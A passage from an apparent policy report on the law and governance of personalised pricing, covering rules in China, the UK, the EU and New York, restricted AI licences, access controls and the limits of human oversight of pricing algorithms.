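China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, forbids companies from using automated decisions to impose "unreasonable differential treatment" on people in prices or other terms. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

The law does not define "unreasonable". China's competition guidelines for online platforms, also from 2021, suggest that a dominant platform may give new users an introductory offer for a reasonable period, or random discounts under fair rules. Consumer rules in force since July 2024 prohibit businesses from charging people different prices for the same thing under the same conditions without their knowledge.

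Complaints of *shashu*, the overcharging of loyal customers, are hard to judge because introductory offers are allowed. A discount for new customers and a surcharge for loyal ones can produce the same prices. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to know what everyone would have paid if the company had set a single price.

Britain's rule for home and motor insurance avoids this problem. Insurers used to attract customers with a low first-year price and then raise it at each renewal, a practice known as price walking. The FCA found that they used complex techniques to identify the customers most likely to renew, and charged them more. It estimated that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average price for their level of risk.

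Since January 2022, UK home and motor insurers may not quote a renewing customer more than they would quote the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel. They can still charge more for a house that is likely to flood or a driver who has had crashes. The rule is relatively easy to check because the insurer can calculate the new-customer price for anyone, and the FCA doesn't need to prove that a model estimated anybody's willingness to pay.

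A rule like this raises prices for some customers. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of new and long-standing customers with the same risk, and charges new customers £200 and long-standing ones £300. If it has to charge everyone the same and wants to keep its revenue, it will charge £250. Long-standing customers save £50, while people who switch every year pay £50 more. The FCA accepted that some of the cheapest deals would disappear, but expected customers as a whole to save £4.2 billion over ten years.

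In 2025 the FCA's own evaluation found that the price gap between new and renewing customers had narrowed considerably, so the rule seems to have achieved its direct aim. It is harder to establish how much customers have saved overall, because the rule applied to the whole market at once and left no similar insurers for comparison. Average motor premiums also rose by about a quarter in 2023, largely because repairs and other claims had become more expensive.

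Under a 2018 EU regulation, a hotel in Paris may not refuse a customer the price on its French website because the customer lives in Poland. The hotel may show different prices on its French and Polish sites, as long as customers can use either site.

### A coupon, a delivery and a storm

Applying the rules to three cases shows most clearly how they differ. In the first, a supermarket sends a loyalty scheme member an online coupon for 20% off coffee because she has bought coffee there five times this year. In the second, a food delivery company charges a customer more because his data suggest that he is unlikely to leave home, an example the FTC uses. In the third, a ride-hailing company raises fares for everyone in a district during a storm.

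| | Loyalty coupon | Higher delivery price | Storm fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | Legal with a notice | Legal with a notice | Legal without a notice |
| New York's 2025 act | Legal with a notice | Legal with a notice | Legal, but may need a notice |
| FTC proposal | Legal if described accurately | Seller should disclose the fact, basis and data types | No disclosure needed |
| New York City's bill | Legal on published terms | Illegal | Legal |

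The coupon is the easiest case for the city's bill, because the customer joined the scheme and the supermarket used only its own purchase records. The supermarket would have to publish the five-purchase condition and give the coupon to every member who met it. If it gave the discount only to members a data broker had classed as poor, the coupon would be illegal, even though it might help people who need it. Under the FTC's proposal, the supermarket could face legal action if it described a price as a reward for loyalty when it had raised the price because of the customer's income.

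Campaigners for a ban have cases like the delivery price in mind. A notice is least useful to someone who cannot easily leave home, because he has few other ways to get food. He could try another app, but it may have similar data. In Maryland the higher price is already illegal if he is buying from a food retailer or delivery service covered by the law. In Europe, data protection law might stop the company even if it gave notice, because a prediction that someone is housebound can reveal a disability, and the company would normally need his explicit consent to use health data to set prices.

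The storm fare is dynamic pricing, but some laws on personalised pricing may still cover it, because an app has to know where a passenger is to apply the fare for that district, and a phone's location is personal data. New York's 2025 act exempts location data used to calculate distance and journey time but doesn't mention demand, which may be why Uber shows the notice. The city's bill and the One Fair Price Act correct this omission by also exempting location data that customers knowingly share and sellers use to assess local supply and demand.

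The exemption would not cover a company that charged one passenger more than her neighbours because she had no rival app on her phone. A storm fare can also still be illegal under New York's separate law against price gouging in emergencies. In 2014, Uber agreed with the state to cap its fares there during emergencies.

### Would shoppers lose their discounts?

Business groups object that bans would end discounts that customers like. NetChoice (2026), which represents online companies, told the city council that its bill would cover the everyday personalised discounts that make groceries more affordable. The Business Council of New York State (2026) gives the example of a shopper who looks at a winter coat online, leaves it in her basket and later gets an email offering an extra 10% off. An earlier version of the state bill would have banned this offer because an algorithm used her browsing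 history to give her a lower price.

Supporters reply that the bans protect ordinary discounts. Senator Rachel May, the state bill's sponsor, says in a New York State Senate statement (2026) that the bill preserves loyalty and other promotional schemes "as long as they are offered fairly". Consumer Reports' *Memorandum in Support of A9349B and S8623B* (2026) says the bill targets prices based on invasive profiles, such as inferences about someone's health, family or income.

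The reply is convincing for loyalty schemes but not for the coat. Under the state bill as passed, the shop could email the customer about a sale open to everybody, but could not give her an extra 10% off because of what she had viewed. In the earlier downloadable game example, replacing personal prices with a single price costs buyer B 2.51 francs and saves buyer A 3.89. A ban would therefore hurt some price-sensitive customers, even if it helped customers overall.

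The exceptions for discounts also let sellers keep much of the profit from personalised pricing. The game company could set its list price at 12.79 francs and offer a half-price coupon to anyone who had previously bought only discounted games. If it published that condition and used no other data, the One Fair Price Act would probably allow the coupon. The act requires discounts to start from a price that the seller has openly offered for a reasonable time, which rules out invented "original" prices, but 12.79 francs would be a price that A actually pays.

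According to anoni.net, the Future of Privacy Forum asked in its comments to the FTC whether the disclosure duty would apply to all personalised prices or only to higher ones, and recommended judging "higher" against the retailer's real internal baseline. This test would expose a fake discount, but not a baseline the retailer had raised to make room for coupons.

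## Restricted licences and access controls

Most laws on personalised pricing are new, and many places have none, but a developer can use a licence to forbid uses that the law allows. Zhao and colleagues proposed restricted licensing as one of two safeguards for ATHENA. Some developers also approve each user, or keep a model on their own servers. Many developers write such restrictions and a few enforce them, but there seems to be no controlled test of whether the restrictions reduce misuse.

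### Licences, gates and hosted models

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued that licences could make limits on the use of AI "legally enforceable". Licences of this kind, often called Responsible AI Licenses, are meant to work as follows:

1. The developer lets people use and copy the model on condition that they avoid a list of forbidden uses.
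2. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must pass on the same condition.
3. Anyone who breaks the condition can lose the right to use the model, and the developer can sue them.

The developer has a much stronger case if copyright protects the model, because breaking a licence condition can then be infringement, even by someone who never signed anything. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright protects models. Copyright normally requires a human author, but a training program produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who agreed to the terms, and a campaign that got the model from somebody else may not have done so.

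A licence would protect ATHENA even less. Copyright covers the code but not the procedure it carries out, and the paper sets out that procedure step by step, so a retailer's programmers could write their own version without accepting a licence.

With gated access, the developer decides who gets the files. This also helps with the contract problem, since everyone who gets access has agreed to the terms. But files can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted it online. With a hosted model, users send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the files, so the developer can monitor requests and close accounts.

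### The terms on models of human choice

| Model or data | Who can get it | Relevant restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Anyone | Meta's Llama policy, including rules on discrimination and sensitive data |
| Centaur's training data | Anyone | None on use |
| Centaur's test data | Anyone who shares contact details and accepts the conditions | No redistribution |
| Interview-based twins of 1,000 people | Under a 2024 plan, researchers whose projects pass a review | Depend on the review |
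| OpenAI's hosted models (October 2025 policy) | Account holders | No political campaigning, manipulation or profiling |
| Anthropic's hosted models (September 2025 policy) | Account holders | No voter targeting or deceptive campaigning |
| ATHENA | Unconfirmed | None found |

Centaur's developers built it on Llama 3.1 and release it under Meta's licence. Marcel Binz's model card, *Llama-3.1-Centaur-70B*, adds no restrictions. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License* refers to a separate use policy, so someone who downloads Centaur has to open both to learn what Meta forbids.

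Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, which the 3.1 version largely repeats, bans disinformation and inferring sensitive facts about people without legally required consent. It also bans "discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct" in providing credit, housing and other essential goods and services. It doesn't mention political campaigning or personalised pricing. A supermarket that used Centaur to charge hurried customers more would break the policy only if the higher price counted as harmful conduct.

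The data have looser terms. Binz released *Psych-101*, the collection of experiments used to train Centaur, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. The separate test data are behind a gate on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The gate is probably meant to keep the answers out of other models' training data, where they would spoil the test, rather than to prevent misuse. The test data also have a Creative Commons licence that allows sharing of unmodified copies, which contradicts the instruction not to redistribute them.

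These terms may matter more in future. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI That Thinks Like Us*, the team plans to add demographic and psychological characteristics to its data, which would make the data more useful for predicting individuals. Binz favours open models that people can run on their own computers, partly because users then keep control of their data.

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed two levels of access to their interview-based digital twins. Researchers in general could see aggregated answers to fixed questions, but the team would review each request to ask individual twins new questions. It is unclear how far they have carried out this plan.

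It is also unclear whether the ATHENA team has applied the restricted licence it recommended. In one answer on the NeurIPS checklist, the team says it has released the code on GitHub, and in another that it will do so once the conference accepts the paper. Zhao and colleagues' project page mentions no licence, and no public repository seems easy to find.

Anyone who ran ATHENA as published would have to accept a company's terms, because the main experiments used hosted models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's October 2025 policy banned classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which could cover a model that scores shoppers by price sensitivity. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's 2025 policies listed personalised pricing as a forbidden use. But Zhao and colleagues also tested ATHENA on a sample of 100 people using two models that anyone can download, and reported that the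 choice of language model made less difference with their method.

The BigScience OpenRAIL-M licence of 2022 has broader terms. It forbids harming people on the basis of "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics". A shopper who paid more because a model predicted that she would accept a high price could argue that she was harmed in this way. The licence also forbids exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm, which is close to the wording of the AI Act's ban.

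### How often the restrictions survive

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with Responsible AI Licenses at the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff and others, 2025) examined roughly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face and found use restrictions on 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. It also examined 308 licences that people had made with an online tool, in which the most popular clauses concerned deception, lawbreaking and malware.

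Popular models are not much more restricted. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with a use policy, while 61.4% had a permissive licence. Nearly a fifth were Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has a usage policy for Qwen but doesn't refer to it in the model cards or licences. American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a user had no real chance to notice.

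A permissive licence can also undermine a use policy published alongside it. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and lists everything people must do when they redistribute the work, which leaves little room for further conditions. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't approve licences that exclude fields of use. A developer who wants to forbid personalised pricing therefore has to give up the open-source label.

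Licence restrictions often disappear as people build on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from models to the software that uses them. In 35.5% of the moves from model to software, developers dropped restrictive clauses by putting their software under a permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports a similar drift when people modify one model to make another. Neither finding shows that anybody used the models or software for a forbidden purpose, but a later user who sees only the permissive licence has no reason to think any use is forbidden.

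A developer may also drop use restrictions from its next model, so someone who dislikes the current terms may only have to wait. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence.

### Enforcement on record

Software can search public code for signs that a program uses a restricted model, but this seldom reveals what the program is for. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* calls tools for checking compliance "severely lacking" and notes that no court has tested the clauses on responsible use. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations of its Llama policy, so it relies at least partly on outsiders to notice them.

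Hosting sites can remove models without going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. Its staff explained one removal by citing a section of the underlying software's licence. A licence can therefore give a host grounds to act, but the people who benefit may be powerful politicians rather than voters or shoppers.

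Companies that host their models have more ways to enforce their terms. For Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic said it might warn users who broke its policy, change their safety settings or suspend them, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). In January 2024, OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips. The Washington Post reported that the group behind the bot had already asked the developer to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology.

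Other breaches were not blocked. In August 2023 the same newspaper asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump. ChatGPT wrote one, although OpenAI had banned campaign material aimed at particular groups five months earlier. The newspaper was testing the rule, but its request looked just like one from a campaign.

Little is known about how often companies enforce their acceptable use policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that 10 of 14 developers had disclosed some details of how they do so. Google said it had taken no action under its policy for generative AI. Even full counts of account bans would be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean strict enforcement or widespread misuse.

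The Cambridge Analytica case is probably the best-documented failure of access controls on personal data. Facebook's terms forbade app developers to sell users' data or pass it to data brokers, but Kogan shared his with Cambridge Analytica's affiliate. Facebook learned of this from *The Guardian* in December 2015. It removed the app, demanded that everyone who had the data delete it, and accepted written assurances that they had. It suspended Kogan and the company only in March 2018, when journalists were about to report that copies still existed. Facebook had done little to check whether people were following its terms.

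Chae and colleagues say it is an open question how use policies affect misuse. They suggest comparing misuse of models with stronger and weaker terms, but admit that cause and effect would be hard to establish. A small experiment could at least test the effect on developers. Researchers could offer freelance programmers paid work on a pricing tool, randomly vary whether the model's licence forbids that use, and count how many refuse.

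### A retailer, a campaign and a pricing vendor

A licence stops a misuser only if they need the restricted model, the terms bind them, someone can detect the breach, and someone will pursue it.

| | Retailer with its own model | Campaign with an open-weight model | Vendor of pricing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they need a restricted model? | No | Seldom | Perhaps |
| Do the terms bind them? | There are none | Only if they chose a model that forbids campaigning | Yes, if the contract covers pricing |
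| Can anyone detect a breach? | – | Seldom | Yes, from the vendor's logs |
| Will anyone pursue it? | – | Probably not | The vendor has little reason to |

A licence can't restrict a company that trains a model on its own purchase records. ZipRecruiter, for example, set personalised prices with standard statistical methods, which anyone can use without permission.

The campaign needs a language model and has many to choose from. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, 223 had an Apache 2.0 licence. In the persuasion experiments, a small open model trained to persuade matched a much larger hosted one. If the campaign runs such a model on its own computers, the developer never sees the conversations. Voters might report a chatbot that lies to them, but few would know which model it used or what its licence allowed.

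Licence terms are most likely to work on the pricing vendor and its clients. The vendor knows who its clients are, has a contract with each, and can see what data they put into the software. It could forbid them to use location or browsing history and cut off anyone who did. But it would be enforcing the rule against its own customers, who may be paying to use exactly that data. If the vendor relies on another developer's model, that developer could require the vendor to impose the restriction, keep logs and allow audits.

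Even then, the penalty may be weak. The Llama licence allows Meta to end the agreement with someone who breaks it, and they must then delete the model, according to a copy of the clause published by ConductAtlas. If switching to another model would cost a company 50,000 francs, a 10% chance of losing the licence costs it only 5,000 francs on average. The developer could also sue for breach of contract, but damages usually compensate for the developer's own loss, and the developer loses no money when a shop overcharges its customers.

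Defenders of licences can reply that most companies obey contracts without being sued. A large retailer's lawyers check the terms of the software it buys, and many would reject a tool whose licence forbids the intended use. A written ban also lets a developer or hosting site act without waiting for a new law. This is a good argument for restrictions that go beyond the law, since a clause against unlawful discrimination adds little for a company that already obeys the law. A clause against personalised pricing could change what that company does in the many places where the practice is legal, but the Llama policy and the 2025 policies of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such clause.

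Restricting access to personal data may do more to limit misuse than licensing models. In Park and colleagues' latest results, Claude Opus 5.5, a hosted model from Anthropic, correctly predicted 72.8% of participants' answers on the General Social Survey when given their interview and survey answers. A Qwen model that anyone can download scored 69.0% with the same information, and 75.2% after training on other participants' answers. The Qwen model scored 62.2% when trained with only demographic facts about each person. Removing the interview and survey answers thus lowered the trained model's accuracy by 13 points, while replacing Claude with the untrained Qwen model lowered accuracy by about four.

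Reviewing who can use the interviews could therefore keep valuable data from a misuser, even if every model were freely available. It would not hinder a retailer or platform that has collected its own data. There is little left to restrict for ATHENA, because the paper explains the procedure, the travel and vaccine data are public, and other companies supply the language models.

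## Human oversight of automated targeting and pricing

A retailer that trains a model on its own sales records doesn't need a licence from anyone, but its staff could check what the model does. Zhao and colleagues proposed mandatory human oversight as their other safeguard for ATHENA. European law already requires such oversight for some automated decisions, though probably not for most advertisements and shop prices. Experiments in other fields suggest that reviewers often miss a system's mistakes. A reviewer who works for the seller may also see a high price as a sign that the system is working.

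### From approving each price to answering complaints

Human oversight can mean several quite different jobs:

| Form of oversight | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects each decision before it takes effect | Slow, and the person may simply follow the system |
| Monitoring | Watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong | Some customers suffer before anyone reacts |
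| Limits set in advance | Decides which data, prices and audiences the system may use | Misses harm within the limits |
| Complaints | Reconsiders a decision after a customer objects | Customers have to know that there is something to object to |

Monitoring can be a weak safeguard. During a hostage-taking in Sydney in December 2014, Uber's software raised fares as people tried to leave the city centre, and the company offered free rides and refunds only after a public outcry.

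Many sellers may not have even that much supervision. According to Spivack, pricing algorithms often run with little or no human oversight.

### A million prices a day

Suppose a seller quotes one million personal prices a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each. That comes to about 8,333 hours a day, or eight-hour shifts for more than 1,000 people. If an hour of their time costs 24 francs, each review costs 0.20 francs. A mortgage lender could easily afford that, but a supermarket that earns an extra 0.05 francs by personalising the price of coffee would lose money. Online shoppers also won't wait while somebody checks their price.

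More staff would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who sees Anna's price of 12 francs can't tell whether she is paying too much without knowing what other people pay. In the earlier example of a shop that charged more in the north of a city, every price looked normal, and the gap between ethnic groups appeared only in the averages.

Reviewers can achieve more by checking random samples. If 1% of prices break a rule, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and reviewing the sample takes two and a half hours. Rarer problems are harder to find. If one price in 10,000 breaks the rule, which still affects 100 customers a day, reviewers need a sample of about 30,000 and 250 hours to have the same chance of finding one.

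Software can instead flag suspicious cases for a person to review. For essential products, Spivack suggests that retailers automatically require a review when an algorithm raises a price above a threshold, or raises it too often in a given period. If one quote in 1,000 triggers a review, one person can check all the flagged quotes in a little over eight hours. But the retailer chooses the threshold and could set it so high that reviews are rare.

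A price cap needs no reviewer. In the ZipRecruiter simulations, the $499 cap prevented most of the loss that personalized prices would have caused customers, but a company less worried about ill will might have set a higher cap.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that no human takes part in. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice set out three conditions for the article to apply:

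- there is a decision
- it is based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling
- it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way

A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore lets people ask for a review after a decision is made, but does not require a person to approve each decision beforehand.

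The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that its clients made the decisions. But banks refused almost all applicants with low scores, and the court held that when a client relies so strongly on a score, producing the score is itself a decision. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, OQ could not have got a proper explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

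The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells estimates of how much customers are willing to pay. If retailers nearly always charge what its software recommends, the company may be making the decision, provided the price affects the customer significantly enough.

Having a human approve every decision may not exempt a company from Article 22. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. In a related case, the court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data in the system that sets fares and pay.

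### Advertisements and prices under Article 22

Most targeted advertising probably falls outside Article 22. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an advertisement based on a simple profile, such as young women in Brussels who like fashion, typically has no significant effect. They made an exception for advertising that is intrusive or exploits a known vulnerability, such as regularly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. The free bet for a former gambler could also fall under this exception, but the reminder about Anna's shoes would not.

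The authorities said that a personalised price could have a significant effect if it was so high that it effectively shut someone out of a product or service. A customer who pays 10% more for coffee has not been shut out. According to Spivack, it is still debated whether Article 22 applies to retail prices. If it does, a shop would usually need the customer's explicit consent to set a personalised price, because it is hard to argue that such a price is necessary for a sale that could take place at the ordinary price.

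The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The article is currently a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A later draft by the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that disagreement had delayed a vote on the wider package.

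### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

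These duties depend on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists systems for placing targeted job advertisements, judging creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and influencing votes. It does not list ordinary retail pricing or advertising for consumer goods. According to AKOS, the postponement to December 2027 covers the whole list.

| Use of a model | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 |
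|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for shoes | Probably not | No |
| Free bet for a former gambler | Possibly | No |
| Targeted job advertisement | Possibly | Yes |
| Chatbot meant to win votes | Unclear | Yes |
| Supermarket coupon | Probably not | No |
| Health insurance premium | Probably | Yes |

The free bet is the most worrying gap in the table. The Act may ban it as manipulation, but if the harm isn't serious enough for a ban, Article 14 does not require the betting company to have anyone oversee the system.

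### Do reviewers catch errors?

Many laws assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green concluded that the great majority of research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff.

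Most of Green's evidence comes from laboratories and from public services such as courts, policing and welfare. Experiments in other fields have found similar problems. According to Walter (2023), participants in a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations from an algorithm. Twenty-seven radiologists in a German study published in 2023 rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

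The experiment closest to pricing examined lending and hiring decisions. In 2025, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported on 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany who chose between applicants with the help of AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

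Reviewers who overrule a system can make outcomes worse. A study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that, among defendants whom the software rated as moderate risks, judges rejected its lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

But people sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child-welfare staff wrong risk scores for some families. A team led by Maria De-Arteaga reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. These workers had other information about each family and time to consider it. Someone who checks a price in 30 seconds has neither, so the mammogram study is probably a better guide to how price checkers would behave.

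In November 2017 ProPublica tried to buy dozens of housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers. Facebook approved every advertisement, nearly all within three minutes, although it had promised months earlier to stop such discrimination. The test shows that Facebook's review process as a whole failed, but it doesn't measure how well human reviewers perform, because the review was largely automated.

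### When the overseer works for the seller

Most of these experiments test whether a reviewer notices a mistake, but a personalised price can exploit a customer even when no one has made one. In the downloadable game example, the seller earned most by charging buyer A 12.79 francs instead of 8.90, at A's expense. A reviewer who checked the seller's data and arithmetic would find no errors. Similarly, a campaign manager who supervises a chatbot may be pleased that it is effective at frightening voters.

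Evidence from car loans suggests that when staff have discretion over prices, their judgement serves the lender. Robert Phillips and colleagues studied a lender whose local salespeople could adjust its listed rates for each customer, and estimated in 2015 that these adjustments raised profits by about 11%. Discretion can also lead to discrimination. In 2013 the American car lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million after regulators alleged that dealers' mark-ups had made more than 235,000 minority borrowers pay more for their loans.

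In interviews after the European loan and hiring experiment, professionals likewise said they put their company's interests before fairness. Training them to recognise automation bias would not change this priority. A company could give its reviewers a written duty to protect customers and stop tying their pay to revenue, but it could also reverse both changes when profits fall.

The strongest reply is that companies have their own reasons to be careful. ZipRecruiter's managers limited its prices, and an internal reviewer can see data that no outsider has. Such restraint works best when customers would find out about unfair prices and could easily leave, but it gives little protection to someone who doesn't know that other people pay less.

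### Auditors, regulators and customers

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval. The same test would suit a seller that offers human review as a safeguard. The seller could plant 100 prices that break its own rules among the ones its reviewers see, and publish how many they catch.

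Outside auditors can check such claims if companies hire them and give them the right data. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, but it doesn't cover a shop that sets prices on its own website. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Researchers who checked 391 employers there found published audit reports from only 18. This shows that an audit rule can produce very few published audits, but it doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers could decide for themselves whether it covered their software.

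Regulators have an advantage as overseers because companies cannot choose or dismiss them. British insurers must send the Financial Conduct Authority data on their prices, and a senior manager must confirm every year that the company does not charge renewing customers more than new ones. This form of human oversight can work because it covers the pricing rule and gives the regulator someone to hold responsible. Outsiders could then run paired-account audits to test whether the reported data match what customers see.

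Customers can also do some of the checking, if they can get an explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check, although her score was good. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* explains that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied and which personal data it used. The court suggested that saying how different data would have changed the result might be enough. For instance, a shop could tell Anna that she would have paid two francs less without her history of buying expensive brands. But this right depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, so it may not cover ordinary prices.

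A right to correct the data helps people less than it seems to, because correcting an error might leave them worse off. Some of the profiles that Kroger shoppers obtained contained wrong guesses about them, but a shopper whom the company had wrongly labeled as poor might lose her best coupons if she corrected the mistake.

Letting customers refuse personalisation would be simpler. People in the EU can already require a company to stop using their data for direct marketing, but they have no equally simple right to refuse personalised prices. California will let people opt out of some automated decisions from January 2027, but only in areas such as housing, education and health care, and its rules exclude advertising.

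A right to a non-personal price would also need a rule for calculating that price. If buyer A could insist on the best single price of 8.90 francs, A would save 3.89 francs and B could keep the discount. The seller would still earn more than by charging everybody the same price. But if the seller could choose the non-personal price, it could choose 12.79 francs, and A would gain nothing by asking for it.
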